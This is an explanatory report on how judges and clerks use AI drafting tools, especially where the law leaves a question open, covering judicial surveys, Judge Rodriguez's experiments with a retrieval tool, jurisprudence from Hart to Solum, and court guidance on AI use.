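# What judges and clerks need from AI drafting tools when the law is indeterminate

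## How does a judicial opinion get written, and where do AI tools come in?

A judicial opinion is the document in which a court announces its decision in a case and explains why. The judge who signs it is responsible for every word, but in American courts a law clerk often writes the first draft. Clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, whom judges hire to research and draft. A judge and their staff are called the judge's chambers. In the last few years, some chambers have also started using AI drafting tools, which search case files, summarise testimony, look up law and sometimes write part of a ruling.

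Much of the worry about AI drafting tools concerns invented cases, but a less visible problem arises when the law is indeterminate, meaning that statutes, earlier rulings and other accepted legal authorities support more than one answer. A clerk can catch a wrong draft on a settled question by checking it against the sources, but a draft on an open question can cite real cases, describe them accurately and still make a choice that belongs to the judge. Where these choices come up depends on how a case moves through a court.

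### Trial courts, appeal courts and precedent

A case starts in a trial court, where one judge, sometimes with a jury, hears witnesses, admits documents and decides what happened. In a trial without a jury, called a bench trial, the judge has to write both findings of fact (what happened) and conclusions of law (which rule applies, and what follows from it). The losing side can usually appeal. An appeal court hears no witnesses. A panel of judges, commonly three, reads the trial record and the parties' written arguments and decides whether the trial court made a mistake that matters.

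Binding precedent connects the two levels. A court must follow earlier decisions on the same point of law by the courts above it, so a federal trial judge in Texas follows the federal appeal court for that region and the US Supreme Court. A court may find decisions from elsewhere persuasive but doesn't have to follow them. Many appeal courts also issue opinions without precedential force, which bind only the parties. Forty-two American states have an intermediate appeal court, and most people who litigate in state court never get a hearing in any appeal court above it (Milner 2025, *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*). Nine of those states let the intermediate court decide an appeal without a written opinion.

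### From the briefs to the signature

In *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, heard the case without a jury and later wrote in *Judging AI* (2025) that it involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. One provision restricted paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots, and the plaintiffs argued that the restriction violated the First Amendment by chilling speech.

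Each side files written arguments, called **briefs**, and the first choice about the law often appears there. In this case the parties disagreed about which test the judge should apply. The plaintiffs wanted strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling public interest and goes no further than necessary. The defendants wanted a more lenient test, known as *Anderson-Burdick*, from a line of Supreme Court cases on election rules. The choice of test strongly affects who wins. The legal standards also changed during the case, which complicated things.

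In many chambers a clerk then reads the briefs and writes the judge a **bench memo**, which summarizes and analyzes the case and sometimes recommends a result. The clerk has to decide which points to present as contested, which cases to put first, and how much space to give the weaker side. Chambers differ in whether the judge or the clerk reads the record first, so some judges first see the legal question as the clerk has framed it.

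**Hearing.** The judge can now ask both sides about the doubtful points, if someone has noticed that they are doubtful. If there is a trial, someone in chambers must later connect the testimony to the legal theories, because lawyers question witnesses about what happened. They ask a witness how a statute changed her conversations with voters, not whether it "impaired her First Amendment rights," and one answer may support several claims.

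The order of these stages also varies. California's constitution withholds judges' pay if they fail to decide a case within ninety days of its submission, a period that starts after oral argument. Milner reports that the state's appeal courts have adapted by drafting the opinion and voting before the argument.

To draft an opinion, someone has to turn a provisional view into reasons. In the Texas case, that meant deciding, among other things, which plaintiffs had standing (the right to bring this particular claim) before reaching free speech. The writer also chooses how broadly to word the rule, and in an appeal court later judges will have to apply those words. Clerks, or staff attorneys who work for the whole court, write most opinions in state and federal courts. Milner argues that writing is part of deciding, because setting out reasons exposes muddle and bias that a quick vote would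 leave hidden. She concedes that nobody has enough information to tell whether drafting by clerks makes decisions better or worse.

**Revision and signature.** A trial judge edits the draft and signs it, and no judge of equal rank has to read it. On an appeal panel, the writing judge circulates the draft to the others. In Tennessee's civil appeals, the writing judge has six months to share a draft, the others have fourteen days to comment, and a judge who disagrees has twenty-eight days to circulate a separate opinion. Many courts also choose whether the opinion becomes precedent. States have rules for this, but in one survey of California appeal judges that Milner cites, a fifth conceded that other factors had also affected what they published.

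### What a language model does

AI drafting tools run on language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answer favors strict scrutiny in the Texas case 55 percent of the time. A clerk who asks once gets a fluent paragraph for one side, but if the clerk asked ten times, four or five of the paragraphs might support the other. Rewording the prompt or a vendor update can also change these odds.

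A model on its own does not look anything up. It produces text that resembles the text it learned from, so it can easily produce a plausible name and citation for a case that does not exist. False content that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In the survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, one judge described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the tool's memo were fake. The judge did not know which product the clerk had used.

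Vendors' main remedy is retrieval. The software searches a defined set of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. Rodriguez found this well suited to trial transcripts, since each statement in the answer can link to the page it came from. Retrieval from a database of real cases also reduces the number of invented ones, but Jaitley and colleagues note that errors about what a real case decided are harder to remove. The answer also depends on which documents are in the set.

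### What chambers use the tools for

Before a hearing, judges use the tools mainly to learn the case file. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she often has AI make timelines and summarise transcripts for settlement conferences. In technical cases she asks it what questions a judge should put to the parties. Some of the output is junk, she said, but evaluating it helps her think. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, uses AI to search long records and summarise testimony. He tells colleagues to double-check everything as they would the work of a first-year clerk.

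Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Other judges use AI tools to draft jury instructions and procedural histories. Goddard and her clerks check draft rulings for hallucinated cases before issuing them.

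In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a federal trial judge in Texas, sees AI's main promise in this organising work, which he says could give judges more time for the contested issues. Separating the two is sensible, but it assumes that organising a file doesn't affect the contested issues. Rodriguez's experiments in the voting case give some reason to doubt that.

He loaded about a thousand documents into a retrieval product from Merlin, which makes software for searching evidence, and asked it how curbside voting works in Texas. He gave an intern a narrower version of the task, limited to one witness on one day of the trial. The software produced its answer in seconds. The intern's summary said the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. The software's summary gave no duration but said that officials regard curbside voting as about as secure as voting indoors. Both summaries were accurate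 and had citations, but in a suit about burdens on voters, it matters which of those facts reaches the judge. The difference may be due only to the intern's narrower assignment, so it is weak evidence about the tool, but it shows how much selection a plain summary involves.

In a second experiment, after he had published his real ruling, Rodriguez asked Merlin, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings and conclusions on the canvassing claim. The software produced 1,685 summaries of the documents, then wrote twelve pages from them. Only two or three pages were relevant, and those were often superficial. On standing, they listed generic grounds without identifying which plaintiff could challenge this restriction. Current models are much stronger, so the quality of the prose is probably the result least likely to still hold.

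Merlin applied strict scrutiny, the same legal test Rodriguez had used. Rodriguez suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants, so their standard appeared more often in the documents. He did not test this, for instance by rerunning the prompt with equal numbers of briefs from each side. If he is right, Merlin chose the standard for a bad reason, but a reader checking the output would have found nothing wrong, because the standard was real, a party had argued for it and the judge agreed with it. In response, Rodriguez narrowed the prompt to findings of fact, partly because Merlin had no connection to a legal database.

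At the time, he said he would not use generative AI to draft any order he filed. By April 2026 he was using it for timelines and draft rulings, according to *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), and the Los Angeles County Superior Court was piloting a tool named Learned Hand.

### How common it is

The best figures for American federal courts come from a survey by Jaitley, Rodriguez and colleagues. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active judges, keeping the proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly.

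| Reported use of AI in judicial work | Judges themselves |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Full drafting was rare, at two judges out of 110. Research was the most common use, and judges reported more of it among their staff (39.8 percent) than by themselves. Research is also when a chambers discovers, or misses, that a legal question is unsettled. One judge wrote that they used AI "only when I have a pretty broad, open-ended question", to be pointed to the right authority.

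These numbers have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for the whole sample, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply. Jaitley and colleagues did not define AI. When they asked about tasks, 51 percent of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Judges were also answering for their clerks, and several said they did not know what their clerks did. Only six appeal judges replied, so we can learn almost nothing from the survey about the courts whose rulings bind others. The survey also leaves out state courts, which handle more than sixty times as many civil cases as federal ones, and it is now a year old.

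The evidence elsewhere is patchier. Researchers for the National Center for State Courts, a US body that supports state judiciaries, interviewed thirteen state and federal judges in October and November 2025. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported that all thirteen used generative AI, but the researchers had picked early adopters. Brazil has gone further in building tools for its courts. The National Council of Justice, which administers the judiciary there, counted 157 AI projects in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025); 61 began in 2024 and 67 in 2025, and most use generative AI. About half the judges and court staff in its earlier survey, *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024), already had experience with such tools. That question is looser than the American one, so the two rates are not directly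 comparable.

American judges have no common policy on whether their staff may use AI. Of the judges Jaitley and colleagues asked, 33.3 percent permitted it (a few of them encouraged it), 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it and 24.1 percent had no official policy. These categories don't fully describe what judges allow. One judge who encourages AI bars it from generating any part of an order or opinion, while another who formally prohibits it lets clerks research with Westlaw's AI. A judge with no official policy lets clerks use whatever they like and holds them responsible for the outcome: "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct."

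That rule is workable for a settled question, where a clerk can check the result. In the Texas case, each side offered a legal test, and a clerk could not have determined which to apply by checking citations. What should a drafting tool do when the law leaves the judge a choice like this?

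## When does the law leave a question open?

Philosophers of law usually discuss legal doubt through a much smaller example than the Texas voting case. In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (Hart 1958). A car is plainly a vehicle, but he thought the rule left doubt about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes.

An electric scooter belongs on the same list. Suppose a city has Hart's rule and fines a woman for riding a scooter along a park path at about the speed of a jogger. She challenges the fine, and a clerk has to tell the judge whether the rule covers scooters.

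### Where the doubt comes from

The scooter is hard to classify because "vehicle" is a vague word. People agree about its standard uses, but the word has no sharp boundary, so even those who know every fact about the scooter, including its weight, speed and motor power, can still disagree about whether it is a vehicle.

An ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. If the rule banned "skateboards or scooters with motors," the clerk would have to decide whether "with motors" describes only the scooters, so that the ban covers every skateboard, or both, so that it covers only skateboards with motors.

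Sometimes the text has a gap. The city's schedule of fines might list one amount for cars and another for motorcycles, but none for other vehicles. If a scooter counts as a vehicle, the judge has a violation with no listed penalty and must decide whether to apply the motorcycle fine or impose none.

Earlier rulings can also conflict. One appeal court in the state may have held that scooters are vehicles under a rule like this one, and another that they are not. If a trial judge's own appeal court has never ruled on the point, both rulings may be persuasive but neither may bind the judge.

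Even a single precedent can leave the question open. *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (Llewellyn, 1950) describes two ways of reading a past case, and lawyers accept both as correct. On the narrow reading, the case has authority only for what the court needed to say to reach its result, and a later court may put it aside because the facts differ. On the broad reading, it has authority for the rule the court chose to rest on, which extends as far as the reason behind it. If the binding court once upheld a fine on a moped rider because motors endanger people on foot, the city will read that case broadly. The scooter rider will answer that the case was about mopeds, which are heavier and faster.

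Courts also rely on canons of construction, traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes, which can conflict. Under one canon, judges give words their ordinary meaning, but under another, a common word can have a technical meaning if that fits what the lawmakers evidently intended. For example, few people would call a scooter a vehicle in conversation, but a state traffic code might define "vehicle" to include anything with wheels and a motor.

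Lawmakers leave some choices to the judge on purpose, by writing a standard instead of a precise rule. If the city may collect "a just amount, up to $500," then $50 and $150 can both be lawful fines, and no research will narrow the range to one figure. Some rules that look precise leave judges a similar choice. Lawrence Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) repeats an example from the law professor Duncan Kennedy. Courts will undo a contract if both sides were mistaken about the "substance" of the deal but not if they were mistaken about a "mere quality," even where that quality was the whole reason for the bargain. Kennedy thought judges used the distinction to weigh fairness without saying so.

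### A settled core and a doubtful edge

Hart called the standard cases the core of a rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, he argued, somebody has to take responsibility for a decision that the words do not dictate. A judge can miss this, he wrote, by picking out three features of a standard car (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treating them as the definition of "vehicle" everywhere. By that test, the electric scooter and an electric toy car are vehicles, but a bicycle and an airplane are not. Teaching notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020) point out that this definition would ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there.

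The conclusion follows logically from the definition, but logic did not supply the definition. A judge who had started from a different feature of cars, such as the need for a driver's license, would have let the scooter in. Hart thought a judge should decide such a case by asking what the rule is for, which need not be a moral question. The scooter's speed matters if the city wanted to protect pedestrians, but its electric motor is hardly a problem if the city wanted clean air and quiet.

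Courts have faced this sort of choice with real vehicles. Hart cites *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the government used a law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines to prosecute a man who had moved a stolen airplane. The appeal court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it.

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought Hart gave the words of a rule too much weight. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would stop local patriots from mounting a military truck there, in perfect working order, as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller doubted that the rule excluded it. Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to mean that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Schauer notes that Fuller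 was attacking Hart's idea of a core and would have had little quarrel with the penumbra.

If Fuller is right, neither people nor software can sort settled questions from open ones just by checking whether a definition fits. But the truck is an unusual case. Nobody needs to study the rule's purpose to see that it bars a commuter from driving across the grass.

### The legal realists

Legal realism is the view, strongest in the United States from the 1920s to the 1940s, that legal rules often do not fix the result of a case and that other factors help to explain what judges decide. It owes much to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts who later joined the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes looked at law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. By "the law" he meant prophecies of what courts will in fact do,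 "and nothing more pretentious."

Holmes accepted that judges reason logically, but he argued that logic can support any result: "You can give any conclusion a logical form." A court can always find an unstated condition in a contract, and the result then follows from that condition. Holmes attributed the court's choice to beliefs about policy or the practice of the community, which the judge may hold unconsciously. He complained that people treat a dissent as if one side had made an arithmetic mistake and would agree after checking. In the scooter case, "vehicles are banned, a scooter is a vehicle, so the fine stands" is a valid argument. The rider's lawyer can make an equally valid argument from the premise that a scooter is not a vehicle.

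In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, divided his cases into plain and difficult ones. He decided the plain ones more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In the difficult ones he went through all the material, thought about it and then waited for a hunch, which he called the "jump-spark connection between question and decision." He looked for legal categories to support the hunch only afterwards. In one patent case he told the lawyers from the bench that he would wait for his mind to "hunch it out." He then found for the inventor and wrote an opinion so full of legal reasoning that the more logical of the two lawyers accepted it as well.

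Hutcheson's account is candid, but it is one judge's recollection of his own mind, and it does not show that hunches are arbitrary. Tommi Ralli's *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (2025) treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides a person to the right path, much as an experienced doctor may suspect an illness before naming the signs. Hutcheson's account does complicate Milner's argument that writing an opinion tests the decision, because it describes a judge who is already an advocate for the result when the writing starts. Hutcheson admitted, though, that a judge who finds no category to support the result will feel uncomfortable.

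In 1930 Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal appeal judge, speculated that people who expect certainty from law are looking for a substitute for the all-knowing father of their childhood. His more durable point was that even under a perfectly clear rule, nobody can predict a contested case without knowing which witnesses the judge or jury will believe. If a park officer testifies that the woman was riding the scooter and she testifies that she was pushing it with the motor off, the outcome is uncertain for a reason that has nothing to do with the meaning of "vehicle," so a notice that the law is open would not cover it.

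Llewellyn made the most detailed case that legal materials can support several different conclusions. He read the opinions that one good state court issued on a single day and counted 26 different ways it handled its own earlier cases, all of which he considered correct. For statutes, he listed 28 pairs of opposing canons under the headings "Thrust" and "Parry," and cited court decisions for both sides of nearly every pair.

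Llewellyn's twelfth pair of canons applies to the park dispute. The thrust is that a court must give effect to plain and unambiguous language, for which he cites an 1875 US Supreme Court decision. The parry is that a court need not do so when a literal reading would lead to absurd or mischievous consequences or thwart the statute's manifest purpose, for which he cites a 1935 Kansas decision. The city argues that a scooter is plainly a vehicle because it has wheels and a motor and carries a person. The rider replies that this reading would also ban motorized wheelchairs, which is absurd, so the court can't be bound by it. The city answers that a scooter is not a wheelchair and that keeping scooters away from toddlers is not absurd.

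Both sides have now used the canons correctly, and the judge still has to decide whether the result is absurd, which depends on what she thinks the park is for. Llewellyn likewise argued that a lawyer has to justify a reading by other means, mainly the good sense of the situation, and that the canon only provides the terms for stating it.

However, the pair is less contradictory than its layout suggests, because it can be read as a single rule with an exception: follow plain words unless the result is absurd. That rule gives one answer for the commuter's car. Llewellyn himself thought judges were constrained. He wrote that the choice among techniques is frequently almost automatic, because a court's traditions and its sense of the case rule out options that remain technically available. He also thought that a technique stops being correct when a judge uses it for anything other than a sensible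 result.

### Justifying a result and explaining it

Holmes and Hutcheson wrote mostly about why judges decide as they do, while Llewellyn's canons concern what the legal materials support. The philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter has separated these claims. In *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (2010), he calls law rationally determinate when the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify exactly one outcome, and rationally indeterminate when they justify more than one. Whether those reasons explain the judge's decision is a question about causes.

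Legal reasons can justify only one result without explaining why the judge reached it. A judge may act out of bad temper in fining a man for driving a truck through the park, even though the legal reasons justify no other result. But if the legal reasons justify two results, they cannot fully explain why the judge chose one of them. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a view about parks, a hunch, or the wording of the draft on the judge's desk.

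Leiter also limits the scope of the realist claim. On his blog, Leiter Reports (2009), he wrote that most realists believed legal reasoning to be indeterminate in most cases that reach appeal, which is a much narrower claim than that it is indeterminate for all legal questions. His reason, given in an abstract on Leiter Reports (2024), is that the realist argument depends on there being equally legitimate but conflicting ways to interpret the same sources, where "legitimate" means what lawyers and judges actually accept. How often such conflicts arise is therefore an empirical question, and in his view the realists supported their claim about appeals with extensive evidence from many areas of law.

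### Replies to the realists

Hart thought the realists were so preoccupied with the penumbra that they had overlooked the core. If there are borderlines, he wrote, "there must first be lines." Hart could cite the realist Llewellyn, who had told law students in a 1930 book that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. In the 1951 edition, Llewellyn called those "unhappy words" and added that one job of law is to control officials, at least in part.

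The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that judges in the penumbra must make a choice the law has not made for them. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules, and that a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a grandson who murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court, with two judges dissenting, refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought that principle was already part of the law, so the case had a right answer and the dissenters missed it.

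Capable judges disagree about which principles best justify the law, and no further authority can settle the disagreement. Solum notes that this is a particular problem for Dworkin, who ties the meaning of a legal text to its justification. Doubt about the justification then becomes doubt about the law. Even so, Dworkin's theory describes well how judges write, because in their opinions on hard cases they almost never admit that the other result would have been just as correct.

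The claim that all law is indeterminate came later, from the critical legal studies movement, a loose group of left-wing scholars who became prominent in the 1980s. In its strongest form, according to Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), the claim is that any result in any dispute can be justified as legally correct. These scholars often argued by finding a counterrule for every rule, as Llewellyn had done with canons. Mark Kelman argued that even easy cases are open when examined closely, according to *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*. In his view, courts leave out lines of reasoning that would have led to a different result, often without realizing it.

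Solum compares all the results a judge could conceivably order in a case, however ridiculous, with the results a judge could square with the legal materials. If the second set contains only one result, the law is determinate for that case. If the two sets are identical, the law is indeterminate. If the second set contains several results but excludes others, the law is "underdeterminate." Most of what lawyers call open questions are underdeterminate, and so are the questions this report calls indeterminate. In the scooter case, a judge could uphold or cancel the fine but could not send the rider to prison for ten years.

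One easy case is enough to refute the strongest claim, that the law leaves every question open. Solum offered one: the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. Girardeau Spann had raised a harder example, arguing that even the constitutional rule that a president must be at least 35 is open. A court might read the rule as requiring maturity and allow a precocious candidate of 34. Solum replied that an immature eleven-year-old would still be ineligible, so Spann had loosened the rule without removing its limits.

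A more philosophical defense of the strong claim relies on doubts about language in general. No rule can include complete instructions for applying it, so one can always invent a reading on which a blue Mercedes stops being a motor vehicle on Tuesdays. Solum accepted that this is logically possible but denied that it matters, because nobody who shares the practice of driving would accept the reading. Daniel Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* has since revived the strong claim with two theorems, one meant to show that examples cannot fix a legal rule and the other that words cannot. Pi concludes that neither precedents nor statutes limit which outcomes are legally correct, and that any regularity in decisions must come from outside the law, for instance from economic pressures or social conditioning. Solum's answer applies here too. If shared habits lead judges and lawyers to read a rule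 the same way, a clerk can treat the question as settled, even though other readings are logically possible.

Some critical scholars retreated to a narrower claim, that all the important or interesting cases are open. Solum found this nearly circular. Mark Tushnet, for instance, had counted every case the Supreme Court decides as interesting, but the Court mostly picks cases because the law on them is unclear. In a later abstract of *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum accepted several weaker claims, such as that the law does not necessarily determine outcomes, but said that they lack the radical implications of the strong one. Ken Kress, another law professor, argued similarly in 1989 that easy cases are everywhere, that law is at most moderately indeterminate, and that this does little damage to the legitimacy of courts.

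### What each view implies for a notice that a point is open

These positions lead to different advice about what a drafting tool should tell a clerk who asks about the scooter.

| Position | Is the scooter question open? | What a notice could properly convey |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | Yes, though the same question about a car is not | The words do not decide this, and the judge must choose in light of the rule's purpose |
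| Fuller | Yes, and clear words would not have closed it | Check the purpose even where the wording seems plain |
| Llewellyn | Yes, if both results make sense of the situation | Accepted techniques support each result, and here they are |
| Leiter | Yes, if lawyers in fact accept both readings | The disagreement exists in the profession, with evidence of it |
| Dworkin | It is hard, but it has a right answer | Judges disagree, and the best answer depends on principle |
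| Solum | Yes, within limits | Which results remain available, and which do not |
| Strong critical view | Yes, like every other question | Nothing useful, since the notice would appear on every point |

Every position in the table except the strong critical view is compatible with a notice that sets out the accepted arguments on each side. The positions differ on whether the notice could also say that both results would be legally correct. Hart and Llewellyn could accept that statement, but Dworkin would call it false. A vendor that builds it into a product takes a side, probably without meaning to, and a judge who agrees with Dworkin would have good reason to object.

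Solum defines a case as hard when the results still available include a win for each side, or when the choice among them substantially affects one of the parties. An open question therefore doesn't always make a case hard. For example, if the officer had no authority to issue the city's fine, the fine is invalid however the question is answered.

### How researchers measure openness

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a legal question is open, so they count disagreements among judges, and dissents are the easiest to count. A dissent shows that at least one judge found the other answer better, but many open questions produce no dissent. If 80 percent of a court's judges would call a scooter a vehicle and 20 percent would not, a panel of three drawn at random and voting independently would be unanimous 52 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Real panels probably hide more disagreement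 than that, because judges talk before they vote and a busy judge may not think a dissent worth writing. Dissents also cannot reveal open questions in trial courts, where a judge sits alone.

Dissent rates can also overstate how often the law leaves a question open. Some dissenters simply get the law wrong, though Holmes objected to treating every dissent as an arithmetic mistake. Dissent is also far more common in the US Supreme Court than in the federal appeals courts, and much of that gap comes from which cases the Court chooses to hear.

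Splits between courts are better evidence that a question is open. If two appeal courts have given opposite, reasoned answers to the same question, the profession evidently accepts both answers. But a split takes years to develop and needs the same question to arise in at least two places. There will be no split over a scooter case that is the first of its kind, and a clerk who finds none might wrongly conclude that the point is settled.

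Researchers can also compare judges who receive similar cases. Where a court assigns cases at random, each judge should get about the same mix, so a large difference in their results must come from the judges. In 2014 Joshua Fischman, a law professor, examined what such comparisons can establish about inconsistency and indeterminacy. They give only a range for how often two judges would disagree if both decided all the cases. If one judge rules for the applicant in 30 percent of cases and another in 60 percent, they would disagree in at least 30 percent. They could disagree in as many as 90 percent if they favored entirely different applicants. If both rule for the applicant half the time, they could disagree in anywhere from zero to 100 percent of cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving many judges an identical file, as Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn did.

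A measure of disagreement among judges, however accurate, cannot distinguish questions on which the law supports more than one answer from questions that some judges got wrong. Agreement does not prove that a question is settled, either. Llewellyn described American courts of 1820 to 1850 as reading precedent freely to serve the general welfare, and those of 1880 to 1910 as putting order in the law first. Judges in either period might have agreed among themselves on a question that judges in the other would have answered differently. Judges with similar training and politics can agree in the same way today, and a tool trained on their opinions would detect no disagreement.

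### How many cases are open?

The best-known figures are estimates by experienced people rather than counts. Llewellyn wrote that in "some six appealed cases out of ten" the court sees the sense of the matter so clearly that lining up the authorities is close to automatic. He was estimating how often judges feel no doubt, not how often the law allows only one answer, since he believed that more than one technically correct answer was always available. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, thought in 1921 that a majority of its cases could reasonably come out only one way. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge in Washington, D.C., suggested in the 1980s that only 5 to 15 percent of his cases were truly hard.

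These are hard to reconcile with Leiter's "most," even though all of them concern appeals. Part of the explanation is that they measure different things, such as how sure a judge feels after studying a case or whether an outsider could build a respectable argument for the other side. Judges also have some reason to think that the law decided their cases. The mix of cases matters too, since a court that must hear every appeal will see more hopeless ones than a court that chooses its cases. Andrew Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, add that some areas of law are more determinate than others, and that scholars have largely overlooked the more determinate ones. A clerk could learn little about a particular tax or free-speech case from a national percentage.

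There is no comparable estimate for trial courts. The share of open cases is probably much smaller there than on appeal, because parties settle or abandon most disputes with an obvious answer and few of the rest are appealed. But counting by case understates how often a draft has to take a position on an open question, because one case can raise many legal questions. If only 2 percent of questions were open and a case raised twenty unrelated ones, about a third of cases would contain at least one open question.

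## What do court rules say about using AI on unsettled law?

Since 2025, courts have advised chambers against using AI for legal analysis, allowed it on conditions, or left the choice to each judge, mostly through recommendations rather than binding rules. Few of these courts mention open legal questions, and those that come close write about "novel" ones.

### Novel questions and open questions

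On July 31, 2025, the US federal judiciary sent all its judges and staff interim guidance on AI, which it has not published. The fullest public account is an October 2025 letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to Senator Charles Grassley. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and should use "extreme caution" when using it for help with novel legal questions. They should independently verify all output and consider whether, and to whom, to disclose their use of AI. The letter also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which their own approved tools may be used.

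No permanent version has replaced this guidance. Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who chairs the judiciary's AI task force, said in September 2026 that the group had prepared 30 recommendations, and more may follow within a year (InternetUA, *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ*, 2026, relaying a Reuters report). In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, Rodriguez told Law360 (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

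European advice on novel questions is stricter. *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) comes from the commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ, from its French name) of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization to which most European states belong. It advises courts not to entrust AI with cases that need "novel normative interpretation," roughly a fresh choice about what a rule should require, or with the analysis of abstract legal principles.

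A question is novel if no court has answered it, but courts have answered many open questions several times, in conflicting ways. In the scooter example, two appeal courts had ruled in opposite directions, so a clerk who read the federal advice literally could decide that the question was not novel and needed no special care. Conversely, some novel questions are easy. Perhaps no court has ruled on whether a park's vehicle ban covers a new model of delivery van, but nobody would seriously dispute the answer.

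Both texts also assume that judges and clerks know whether the law on their question is settled. A clerk who has spotted a conflict between two appeal courts will probably be careful anyway. But a clerk who asks a drafting tool for the rule and gets one fluent paragraph may have no reason to suspect that there is a second answer, and that clerk needs the warning.

### Legal research and legal analysis

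Courts disagree more openly about whether chambers may use AI for legal research and analysis in general. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) is among the more permissive guidelines and appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute. Five judges, including Rodriguez, Goddard and Schlegel, wrote it with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, and all six speak only for themselves. The guidelines accept AI for legal research if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities and the user remembers that the tool can make errors. Judges may also use AI to check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant cases. The listed drafting uses include routine administrative orders and corrections to draft opinions, but not the reasoning of a contested ruling.

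Five of the six published a longer handbook in August 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*, the handbook treats delegating substantive reasoning as high-risk or inappropriate, and recommends that each chambers write down which uses it permits and prohibits. That account's examples of substantive reasoning are judging credibility and weighing evidence, which both concern facts. The handbook also favors tools that generate text only from primary sources they have retrieved. That makes the sources easier to check, but in the Texas voting case a tool with perfect retrieval could have found real authority for both strict scrutiny and the more lenient test.

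The local courts of Washington, D.C. also allow the use of AI for research. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that their July 2025 policy bars users from delegating decisions to AI, while a guide for support staff lists legal research and even predicting case outcomes as permissible uses.

New York is more restrictive. *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) announced an interim policy that requires all the state's judges and court staff to use only approved AI products, and only after training. The policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing, even on a private system, because it may invent citations and analysis. Staff who use the AI features in established legal research services must verify the results. None of the products on the October 2025 approved list, which included Microsoft's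 Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, was built for legal research. By January 2026, more than 200 judges and employees had completed a pilot of Copilot Chat, according to *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (New York State Unified Court System, 2026).

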